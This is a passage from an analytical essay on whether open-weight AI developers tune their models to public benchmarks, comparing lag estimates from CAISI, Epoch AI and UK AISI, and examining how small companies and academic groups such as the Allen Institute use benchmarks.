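The contrast fits the suspicion about public tests, but several weaknesses in the data could exaggerate it. Some hidden questions were not fully hidden from closed developers. OpenAI had access to most of FrontierMath, and closed developers could have recorded ARC-AGI puzzles that testers sent to their servers. If this helped closed models cross thresholds earlier, the gap on hidden questions would look too large. Testers also avoid sending hidden questions to Chinese developers, so they often run the open-weight models through other hosting companies, whose technical mistakes can lower the scores. For the public tests, developers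 themselves reported about 70% of the GSM8K scores and most of the MMLU scores. If open-weight developers reported especially flattering results, the gap on public tests would look too small, though self-reported scores mostly affect the estimates for 2023 and 2024.

With only six or seven data points per benchmark, spread over several years, a few missing results could also noticeably change the study's estimate for hidden questions. One commenter noticed that the study had no score for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, on the hidden puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. CAISI had measured 46%, but under different conditions from the other results. The researchers agreed that an official score of about 46% would have put the model roughly five months behind some closed models and eight or nine months behind others. A five-month gap is no larger than the gap on public benchmarks.

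The most serious difficulty is that the two groups contain different kinds of task. Seven of the nine public benchmarks are exam-style questions on mathematics, science or general knowledge, and the other two test programming. The hidden-item group includes METR's long tasks, abstract puzzles and unusual machine-learning problems. Open-weight models may be worse at unusual or long tasks whether or not the questions are public. The study found a larger gap on reasoning than on other abilities, but all three of its reasoning benchmarks had hidden questions, so the effect of hiding the questions can't be separated from the effect of the task type.

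An older experiment avoided this problem. In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote GSM1k, a set of about a thousand new school arithmetic problems meant to match GSM8K in style and difficulty, and kept it hidden. Some model families, including Microsoft's Phi and Mistral's models, did systematically worse on the new problems than on the public ones. The leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic showed little sign of this. Because both sets tested the same skill, the drop is much better evidence of overfitting, which means learning the test better than the skill behind it.

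But GSM1k is evidence about particular developers in 2024, not open-weight developers in general. We can't generalize from Phi and Mistral models to those of DeepSeek or Z.ai, whose best models now do much harder work than school arithmetic. A version of GSM1k for a current programming benchmark would be more informative than another comparison of dissimilar tests.

### Four months or eight?

Other estimates of the lag are also hard to compare because they use different tests and different rules for deciding when one model has caught up with another.

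| Comparison | Tests | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Forum study, open-weight against closed models | Nine public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| Forum study, open-weight against closed models | Eight hidden-item benchmarks | 8–10 months |
| Epoch AI, open-weight against closed models | Combined index of many benchmarks | 4 months |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro against US models | Benchmarks in five fields | 8 months |
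| CAISI, GLM-5.2 against US models | Benchmarks in four fields | About 6 months |

Epoch AI's estimate covers January to May 2026 and uses its Capabilities Index (Edwards and Emberson, 2026, *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*). For each day, Edwards and Emberson took the best open-weight model available and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty, they resampled the benchmark scores many times and recalculated the index each time. An open-weight model counted as having caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of these samples.

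That rule is generous, because a model can meet it and still probably be worse. When Edwards and Emberson required the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score, the lag grew from four months to six. This kind of estimate also can't show whether developers fit their models to public tests, because the index combines all its benchmarks into one score. If a developer inflated its scores on some of them, its index score would be partly inflated too.

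The estimated lag also depends on which models are compared. Epoch AI had earlier put the average lag of open-weight models at three months between January 2023 and October 2025. It also found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. The second comparison leaves out American open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, which were among the best available for part of that time.

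The lag may have grown since the spring. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* cites an Epoch AI estimate of six to seven months between Z.ai's GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at about seven months on a less familiar kind of test, questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

### Tests chosen by the developer and by CAISI

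DeepSeek's own results suggested that its V4 Pro model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. But in CAISI's tests, it performed more like GPT-5, which was about eight months old (CAISI, 2026).

CAISI ran the model on its own rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Poor hosting therefore probably doesn't explain the difference. CAISI had also chosen its benchmarks before seeing the results. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, one of the models it appeared to match in DeepSeek's results.

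| Benchmark | Questions | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | Hidden | 63% | 46% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Hidden | 60% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cybersecurity) | Public | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | Public | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (science problems) | Public | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | Public | 91% | 90% |
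| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 92% | 97% |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | Public | 95% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | Public | 94% | 96% |

V4 Pro was far behind on both hidden-item benchmarks and roughly level on most of the public ones. On the cybersecurity benchmark, however, it was 14 points behind even though the problems are public (CAISI estimated the model's score from part of the test). DeepSeek's technical report had featured none of the three benchmarks with the large gaps. The results are therefore consistent with DeepSeek having tuned its model to the tests it advertises, but also with the simpler explanation that it tested the model on many benchmarks and advertised the ones on which it did well.

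The scores above 90% are weak evidence either way, because both models are close to the maximum on those benchmarks. This ceiling may partly explain why V4 Pro scores almost the same as the other model on four of the six remaining public benchmarks.

CAISI's figure of eight months also depends on how it combines the tests. CAISI uses a statistical model in which each AI model *i* has a capability *θ*ᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*ⱼ, and the probability of success is 1/(1 + exp(*δ*ⱼ − *θ*ᵢ)). It gives each of the five fields equal weight when fitting this model, so abstract reasoning, represented by ARC-AGI-2 in these results, counts as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together. Opus 4.6 scored 199 points higher than V4 Pro on the resulting scale, which means its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high.

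The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that CAISI probably has a political agenda. Choosing the benchmarks in advance partly addresses this concern. Outsiders can also repeat the public tests, but they can't check PortBench in the same way.

Results for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, are more mixed. Z.ai placed the model's programming ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% there, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 78.0% for GPT-5.5. On the public SWE-bench Verified, it scored 75.3%, about six points behind GPT-5.5 and 12 behind Opus 4.8. The public test therefore makes GLM-5.2 look much closer to GPT-5.5 but only somewhat closer to Opus 4.8.

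CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. This assessment did not include ARC-AGI-2, so the change of tests may partly explain why GLM-5.2's lag was shorter than V4 Pro's.

In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier. CAISI put it at about the level of Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the same four-month gap on its own 70 cybersecurity tasks, and a five-month gap for V4 Pro. In UK AISI's 2025 evaluations, open-weight models had been six to ten months behind. GLM-5.2's relatively strong performance counts against the claim that open-weight models do well only where their developers advertise, because Z.ai had reported no cybersecurity results. But cybersecurity overlaps with programming, so practice for programming benchmarks may have helped.

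Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, again looked much better on its developer's tests than in outside testing. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5 on 12. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives its results on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn known flaws in Chrome's software into working attacks. K3 never reached the most serious stage, running code of the attacker's choice, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models, which ran without some of the safeguards in their public versions, reached it in 20 on average. ExploitBench is a public benchmark, so a large gap can appear even when the questions aren't hidden.

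### What open-weight developers advertise

Release announcements show more directly which benchmarks these developers care about, or at least want others to notice. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded all 231 benchmarks named in the announcements of 139 models that 11 developers released in 2025. Ninety-four of the models were open-weight, 35 were closed, and ten were fully open-source.

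They ranked the benchmarks by √(*d* × *r*), where *d* is the number of developers that highlighted a benchmark and *r* is the number of releases in which it appeared. A benchmark that four developers highlighted across nine releases scores 6. This prevents a company with dozens of releases from deciding the ranking alone.

LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, ranked first among open-weight releases and fourteenth among closed ones. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, ranked second and sixteenth, and the original MMLU sixth and thirty-fifth. MMMU, which combines images and text, and Aider Polyglot, a programming test, were more prominent in closed releases. MMMU ranked second there and eleventh among open-weight releases, while Aider Polyglot ranked eighth and twenty-second. AIME 2025, the school mathematics contest, ranked third in both groups.

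So open-weight developers do advertise different benchmarks, including some older ones on which most leading models had scored close to full marks. One reason may be cost, since multiple-choice questions and short programming problems are cheap to run and mark. Older benchmarks may also be more convenient for readers, who can use them to compare a new model with many earlier ones. But the difference may depend more on where developers are based than on whether they release their weights. LiveCodeBench ranked first among Chinese developers and sixth among Western ones, and four of the 11 developers were Chinese. The rankings also count only what developers advertise, which is weak evidence of what guides their training.

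Open-weight developers can also build their own tests. At least one release in 2025 advertised a score on a set of problems that DeepSeek had assembled from LeetCode, a website where programmers practise for job interviews. OpenAI did this much more often, highlighting ten of its own benchmarks. That fits the view that the largest closed developers depend less on other people's tests, but it doesn't show how many unpublished tests either company has.

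Baack and colleagues also found that 146 of the 231 benchmarks (63.2%) were each highlighted by only one developer, and that 38.5% appeared in a single release. Most public benchmarks are therefore not a common target for the industry. The true share that developers ignore must be even larger, because the dataset includes only benchmarks that appeared in at least one announcement. Most open-weight developers will probably leave a new benchmark out of their announcements.

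### What else could explain the gap?

A developer can produce a model that does unusually well on public benchmarks without paying attention to them, for instance by distillation, which means training it on a closed model's answers. *GLM-5.2 is the new best open model*, a forum post, argues that distilled models do well on common tasks and on tasks that resemble benchmarks, but poorly on rarer ones. Its author would be very surprised if Z.ai had not relied heavily on Claude's answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* also suggests distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak cybersecurity results.

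The explanation is plausible because a developer can collect answers only to the requests it thinks of making. If it asks Claude to fix a million ordinary software bugs, its own model will learn a lot about ordinary bugs and less about rewriting a whole program in another language. That model would then do better on SWE-bench Verified than on PortBench, as GLM-5.2 did. It could also inherit habits that Anthropic had taught Claude with public benchmarks in mind. Those benchmarks would then have influenced the open-weight model even if nobody at Z.ai had looked at them.

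American officials believe that distillation is widespread. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September the FBI, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers of extracting abilities from leading American models. The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to distillation. Both statements come from one side of a political contest, and several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. Even if the officials are right about where the abilities came from, their claim doesn't explain why a model is weaker on one test than on another.

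New obstacles to distillation may help to test whether it has been holding up open-weight models' public scores. If it has, those scores should fall further behind closed models' as copying gets harder. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation in October, and closed developers now hide more of their models' reasoning. But the American government has also tightened access to chips, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed releases because it had too few. A growing lag would therefore be hard to attribute to either cause.

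The shortage of computing power could explain part of the contrast. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5. Its estimate for GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵, about 11 times as many. Kimi K2.5 came out almost six months after GPT-5 and scored slightly lower on Epoch's index. A developer with much less computing power might train its models mainly on the most common kinds of task and accept weaker results elsewhere. Its reason for this focus would be limited computing power, even if public benchmarks helped it decide which tasks count as common.

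A lack of users could have a similar effect. Anthropic can see where Claude fails during millions of programming sessions and turn those failures into training tasks. The forum study speculates that such feedback gives the largest closed developers an even bigger lead on real work than on hidden-item benchmarks. An open-weight developer with little feedback might rely on public benchmarks because it has few other ways to find weaknesses. In that case, a lack of users and a reliance on public benchmarks would be parts of the same explanation.

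The size of this disadvantage varies widely. Alibaba has a huge number of customers, and DeepSeek offers its models through its own service as well as for download. Companies like these can collect ratings and run A/B tests as closed developers do. The best evidence about the role of users would come from comparing open-weight developers with and without popular services on the same hidden questions.

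### Does fitting to public tests speed anything up?

Open-weight models are five months behind on one set of benchmarks and nine months behind on another. Even if their developers do fit models to public tests, the four-month difference doesn't show that public benchmarks sped up development by four months, because both lags were measured while public benchmarks existed.

A company's models could be five months behind on public benchmarks and nine months behind on hidden questions whether the benchmarks slowed its progress or sped it up. Suppose preparing for the benchmarks took its researchers away from more useful work, and its models might otherwise have been only eight months behind on hidden questions. The benchmarks would then have delayed real ability by a month while making the models look better. Suppose instead that the researchers used the benchmarks to discover which training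 methods work, and the models improved in general. Without the benchmarks, the models might have been 12 months behind on hidden questions, so the benchmarks would have sped up real ability by three months.

The evidence on GLM-5.2 somewhat supports the second possibility. If Z.ai had achieved its programming scores mainly by memorising questions, the model probably wouldn't have come within four months of the frontier on UK AISI's cybersecurity tasks. It must have learned programming skills that it could use elsewhere. But Z.ai might have taught it those skills without any public benchmark, since customers in China want programming models as much as those in America do, and Z.ai might have copied some of the skills from Claude.

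PortBench suggests that the learning carried over only partly. A company that prepares its model for short, well-defined bug fixes may neglect the persistence and planning needed to rewrite a whole program. Without a public test of bug fixing, Z.ai might have spent some of that effort on longer tasks, or it might have had less idea of how to improve the model. Which is more likely depends on Z.ai's private tests, and open-weight developers publish even less about theirs than OpenAI and Anthropic do.

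## How much do small companies and academic groups depend on public benchmarks?

A small company or a university group can rarely match a large developer's internal evaluations, partly because it lacks some of the necessary specialists. Daniel, Ibañez and colleagues (2026), in *On the missing benchmarks layer and a potential solution*, identify four kinds of expertise that a single benchmark requires. A test of whether a model can pick out medical terms in Mexican health records, for instance, needs a clinician to decide which answers are correct, a machine-learning engineer to write the scoring program, a statistician to choose a representative sample and a developer to make the test run reliably. A computer science department may lack the clinician, and a small clinic lacks the other three specialists.

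Computing power is the other large expense. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, itemises the cost of its SmolLM3 model in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025). SmolLM3 has three billion parameters and is small enough for a phone. The company ran more than 100 trials of possible changes to the model's design or training data. The trials and some debugging took 161,280 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one graphics chip working for one hour), and the main training run took another 276,480. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is about $320,000 for trials and debugging and $550,000 for the main run.

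These trials would have cost about the same with private tests, because most of the money goes to training the models. A public benchmark saves a small group the expert work of writing and checking questions, but a group that can't afford the trials can't use the benchmark to guide training.

Small groups also have few users. A university group usually has none to learn from through ratings, payments or A/B tests, so benchmarks are its main source of feedback.

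### What people do with the scores

For *More than Marketing?*, researchers interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, six of them as doctoral students or professors. Eight worked on products, including a nurse, a software developer and a venture capitalist, and three worked in policy. The study doesn't give the size of their employers, so it is only indirect evidence about small companies.

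Participants who worked in research relied on benchmarks most. One doctoral student said he couldn't do his job without them, because with a benchmark "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". A research engineer said that without benchmarks he couldn't tell how a new technique compared with the best existing models.

Product teams often used benchmarks to catch problems. One scientist said that when a score dropped, colleagues would look for a mistake or undo a change that had been too aggressive, sometimes late at night before a release. A software developer had seen people make small changes to code because of a benchmark, but never decide whether to launch because of one. One policy staff member needed to know what a model can do in absolute terms, whereas a benchmark mostly shows which of two models is better.

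The interviewers also labelled passages of the transcripts by subject. Fourteen passages were about using benchmarks to identify what additional data a model needed. In ten passages a decision followed directly from a result, in 14 the result influenced a decision, and in two it had no influence. These passages come closer to showing that benchmarks redirect developers' work than a score in a launch announcement does. But these are counts of passages, so one talkative participant could account for several, and they include passages about benchmarks that people had built for themselves.

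Some participants built their own tests when the public ones didn't fit. An AI engineer was writing tests for particular industrial uses because public benchmarks didn't cover what end users do and value most. A scientist who tested safety features needed questions that matched his company's policy. One medical team built a benchmark because it thought others were neglecting an important aspect of medicine. A chief technology officer found no benchmark for the data his customers cared about, but his company examined the model's answers by hand instead of building one.

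So when a company has no suitable public benchmark, it may build a private one or manage without any. Another general benchmark would probably have made little difference to these people, who had already rejected the existing ones as irrelevant.

The interviews are limited evidence because people described their own behaviour, the interviewers found many of them through personal contacts and social media, and only a few had decided against using benchmarks. The answers are also two years old, and much of the newer evidence comes from teams' written accounts of how they built a model.

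### Publishing papers

Academic researchers also follow public benchmarks because they need to publish. One participant, who led an AI team, said that a paper won't get published if its method doesn't beat the benchmark. A doctoral student complained that conferences reject papers without benchmark results but also tend to reject papers that only propose a new benchmark. Students therefore have a strong reason to work on existing tests rather than write new ones.

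If this is right, a public benchmark can redirect academic effort even when researchers already have enough tests, because reviewers treat a good score on it as proof of progress. Another doctoral student thought that a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem. Both effects influence which problems academics choose, but the interviews can't show whether the field as a whole moves faster, since the same students would presumably have worked on something else.

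Academics increasingly compete on tests that companies wrote. Baack and colleagues found that, of the people who wrote the benchmarks that developers highlighted in 2025, 39.0% worked in academia and 43.9% in industry. For the highlighted benchmarks released that same year, the shares were 33.0% and 49.3%. A large company that publishes a benchmark may therefore get academics to work on a problem it cares about without paying them.

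### How benchmarks set the training data for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes its models' training data, code and intermediate versions as well as their parameters, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how benchmarks influence its decisions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute's researchers chose the data for two models, one with 32 billion parameters and one with seven billion. They had collected more than nine trillion tokens of text and had to decide how much of each kind to put into a mixture of about six trillion.

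1. They assembled 43 test tasks, mostly public benchmarks or adaptations of them. To group similar tasks, they used 23,000 scores from 70 existing open-weight models and put two tasks together if they ranked the models in a similar order.
2. They trained many tiny models, each on a different random mixture of the data. A tiny model had 30 million parameters, about a thousandth of the final number. They trained about five for each category of data, so 24 categories would require about 120 models.
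3. They scored every tiny model on the easier version of the test suite.
4. For each task, they fitted an equation that predicts the score from the proportions of the mixture.
5. They chose the mixture with the best predicted average score, with limits on how often the model could see the same text.

Models this small do no better than guessing on many benchmarks, so for the third step the team measured how much probability each model assigned to the correct answer. The score is −log₂(*p*)/*n*, where *p* is that probability and *n* is the answer's length in bytes (an ordinary letter or digit is one byte). Lower is better. For a four-byte answer, a model that assigns a probability of 1/16 scores 1, and a model that assigns 1/4 scores 0.5. The second model is closer to the correct answer, even though both may still answer wrongly.

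Web pages about mathematics rose from 0.4% of the text the team had collected to 2.6% of the final mixture. Computer code rose from 1.5% to 6.9%, and ordinary web pages fell from 87% to 76%. Benchmarks therefore directly changed this project's training data. Because the procedure optimises an average over tasks, adding ten programming tasks to the suite would probably have raised the share of code further.

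But the team had picked benchmarks for mathematics, programming and science because it already wanted models that were good at them. It used the benchmarks to turn this aim into percentages. Without public benchmarks, the team would have had to write dozens of tests or choose the proportions by judgement. It could have written some of the tests, as it did with a set of six basic-skills tasks for this project, but several of its other new tests were reworked public benchmarks, such as programming problems translated into 17 programming languages.

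Ettinger and colleagues set aside four public benchmarks and ran them only after the release, to guard against fitting the model to the suite. The table compares the 32-billion-parameter version with its predecessor on the two subjects where the tests match most closely.

| Subject | Kind of test | OLMo 2 | Olmo 3 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Used during development | 53.9 | 61.9 | 8.0 |
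| Mathematics | Set aside | 22.0 | 29.6 | 7.6 |
| Programming | Used during development | 20.5 | 39.7 | 19.2 |
| Programming | Set aside | 8.2 | 21.8 | 13.6 |

The gains are only roughly comparable because the scales differ, but most of the improvement evidently carried over to tests the team hadn't used to make decisions. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports the same for the previous generation. This is good evidence that a small developer can use public benchmarks to build a more capable model as well as to raise its scores. It doesn't show how much of the gain came from the benchmarks, because Olmo 3 also differs from its predecessor in other ways. The held-out benchmarks also resemble the ones that guided the team's decisions, since both consist of short problems with definite answers.

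The Allen Institute is also far richer than most academic groups. Training the larger model took about 56 days on 1,024 chips, which would cost about $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour. But poorer groups can afford some trials on small models. Hugging Face's trial models had one billion parameters, more than 30 times as many as the Allen Institute's tiny ones, but each trial took only about a day and a half on eight chips, which would cost roughly $600 at the same rate. The company tested most of these models on public benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense, using 1,000 questions from each.

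Not every public benchmark is suitable for choosing training data with small models. For *DataDecide* (2025), researchers trained models of 14 sizes on 25 datasets to test how well small models predict which dataset is best for a larger one. Results on MMLU took relatively little compute to predict, while those on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations, were difficult to predict at every size. Hugging Face had dropped SocialIQA from its trials because the scores were too noisy.

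The tests that guide small developers' choice of data are mostly old and easy, which matters to people who worry about new benchmarks. The 500 machine-learning experiments imagined at the start couldn't guide that choice, because a model with 30 million parameters would fail them all. A small group might still use such tasks later in training or to test a finished model. Baack and colleagues' data are consistent with this, since MMLU, which dates from 2020, was the most prominent benchmark in the announcements of fully open models, though only ten of the releases they studied were fully open.

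Small developers may also come to need benchmarks less for choosing data. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) calls it standard practice to rank datasets by small models' benchmark accuracy or by how well those models predict text. It tests other measurements of small models that could rank datasets without any benchmark. Even if these work well, developers will still want benchmarks to compare finished models. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) used the Olmo 3 suite to compare a new design with the old one, and the new model led in mathematics by only half a point, a difference too small for anyone to detect by trying out the two models.

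### Adapting someone else's model

Most small companies that work with AI never train a model from scratch. They write instructions for an existing one, connect it to their data and arrange several steps into a workflow. Daniel and colleagues describe programs, such as DSPy, that can automate part of this. Suppose a company wants to extract payment dates from Spanish invoices and has 200 invoices labelled with the correct dates. The program tries different instructions, perhaps adding an example or a second step that checks the date. It then runs each version on the invoices and keeps the changes that raise the score, a form of hill-climbing that leaves the model itself unchanged.

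Daniel and colleagues conclude that Latin American companies can't adapt foreign models well because the region has too few benchmarks. For example, they say a model trained on European or North American farm images won't reliably recognise pests on Colombian coffee crops. Their reasoning is plausible, but they offer no measurements and are promoting LatamBoard, their own website for regional benchmarks.

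The argument also shows only that a company needs a test, not that the test must be public. The invoice company could test on its own records, and would probably prefer to, since public invoices might look quite different from its customers'. Daniel and colleagues invite companies to publish their internal benchmarks, so they evidently expect some companies to have them. A public benchmark would matter most to a company that has no records yet, or whose staff can't judge which answers are correct.

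If a public benchmark helps such a company, the company gets more use from an existing model. This may increase sales at OpenAI or Anthropic, but it doesn't directly make the next model more capable.

Companies that make programming tools can build their own tests especially easily. Cursor, which makes a popular one, draws the tasks in its internal suite, CursorBench, from its own engineers' work. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026) explains that Cursor traces finished code back to the request an engineer gave the coding agent, which yields both a task and a known solution. The task descriptions are short and vague, like real requests. Cursor combines the results with data from live use, and claims that, compared with public benchmarks, its suite separates models better and more closely matches developers' experience.

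The tasks come from Cursor's staff, not its customers, so even a company with a few dozen programmers could collect similar ones. But this works because programmers are typical users of a programming tool. A company of 30 engineers that sells software to hospitals can't get realistic medical tasks from its own staff, so it must pay doctors, persuade its customers to help or rely on a public benchmark.

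*Introducing FrontierCode* describes a benchmark that Cognition, another programming company, built with open-source maintainers. Its task descriptions are a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and scores depend partly on code quality.

Cursor is no longer a small company, though. Amplifying, a website that tracks AI companies, puts Cursor's staff at about 700 and reports the company's claim that it serves 60% of the Fortune 500. Cursor now publishes a leaderboard for CursorBench, and Epoch AI includes the scores in its collection. Other companies can therefore see how their models compare on a test that began as an internal evaluation.

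### Does the progress reach the largest developers?

The simple model of time saved used a pass-through of 5%, meaning that 5% of a small developer's speed-up carries over to the frontier. That figure is invented, and there is little evidence about the actual value.

Large companies can adopt smaller ones' ways of using public benchmarks through published methods. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), from Hugging Face, sets three conditions for using a benchmark in small trials: scores should be better than guessing, rise fairly steadily during training, and vary little between runs. Eight months later, a team at IBM, a much larger company, applied the same conditions when it chose 11 benchmarks for its own trials, as *GneissWeb* (2025) acknowledges. But IBM doesn't build leading models, and the conditions probably saved its researchers only some trial and error.

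Developers also copy each other's model designs. According to Hugging Face, the first Qwen models started from the design of Meta's Llama, and Moonshot's Kimi K2 started from DeepSeek-V3's. These companies all release open weights, and they have far more money than a university group. The examples show that developers save time by copying published work, but not that OpenAI or Anthropic copies from small groups.

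OpenAI and Anthropic could be doing so without outsiders knowing, since they disclose little about how they train their models. They might also have discovered the same methods earlier, as Christiano's point about independent discovery suggests. A method that works on a small model may not work on a large one. In Hugging Face's experience, one can safely reject a change that makes small models worse, but a change that makes them better needs further testing. A large developer that reads an academic paper therefore often gets an idea that it still has to test.

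Progress may also pass from academic groups to large developers through hiring. A doctoral student who has spent four years raising benchmark scores has learned skills that a large developer would pay for, and a high score helps the developer find that student. This seems likely to matter, but nobody has measured how much progress spreads through hiring. Of the roughly 2,400 people who wrote the benchmarks in Baack and colleagues' dataset, about 43, or less than 2%, listed both an academic and an industry employer. That figure is only a small clue to the overlap between academia and industry, because it leaves out everyone who changed jobs later and covers people who write benchmarks, not those who train models.

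Academic models probably compete too weakly to put much pressure on the largest developers. Olmo 3.1 Think was the strongest fully open reasoning model at its release, but it scored 57.5% on GPQA's science questions, while Alibaba's Qwen 3 model of the same size, trained on about six times as much text, scored 67.3%. The best open-weight models put more pressure on closed developers, although they also lag behind closed models by months. If academic work helps those open-weight models improve, it could affect OpenAI indirectly, for instance by forcing it to release a better model sooner or lower its prices.

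A large developer can also buy a smaller one. SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, bought Cursor in 2026 after supplying computing power to train Cursor's own models. Amplifying reports that SpaceX plans to use a jointly trained model in Cursor and xAI's programming tool, Grok Build. If that happens, Cursor's progress will reach a large developer directly. Some of Moonshot's progress may reach it too, because Cursor built its models on Moonshot's open ones, though Cursor says more than 85% of the latest version is its own work. Public benchmarks may have contributed little here, since Cursor had its own tests.

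Customers' tests can reach large developers without an acquisition. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article about Claude Fable 5, says that Cursor runs all models through CursorBench. Anthropic has good reason to find out why a model does badly on a major customer's test, but the article doesn't say that the company has ever changed a model because of one.

None of these examples includes an estimate of time saved. To produce one, someone would have to list methods that small groups developed with public benchmarks, then ask staff at the largest developers which of them they had used and whether they already knew them. METR's visit to Anthropic shows that a developer will sometimes give outsiders this kind of access. Until someone does this, the evidence is compatible with a pass-through of either 0.1% or 20%. In the simple model, public benchmarks would speed up the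 frontier mainly through large developers if the pass-through were 0.1%, and mainly through small ones if it were 20%.
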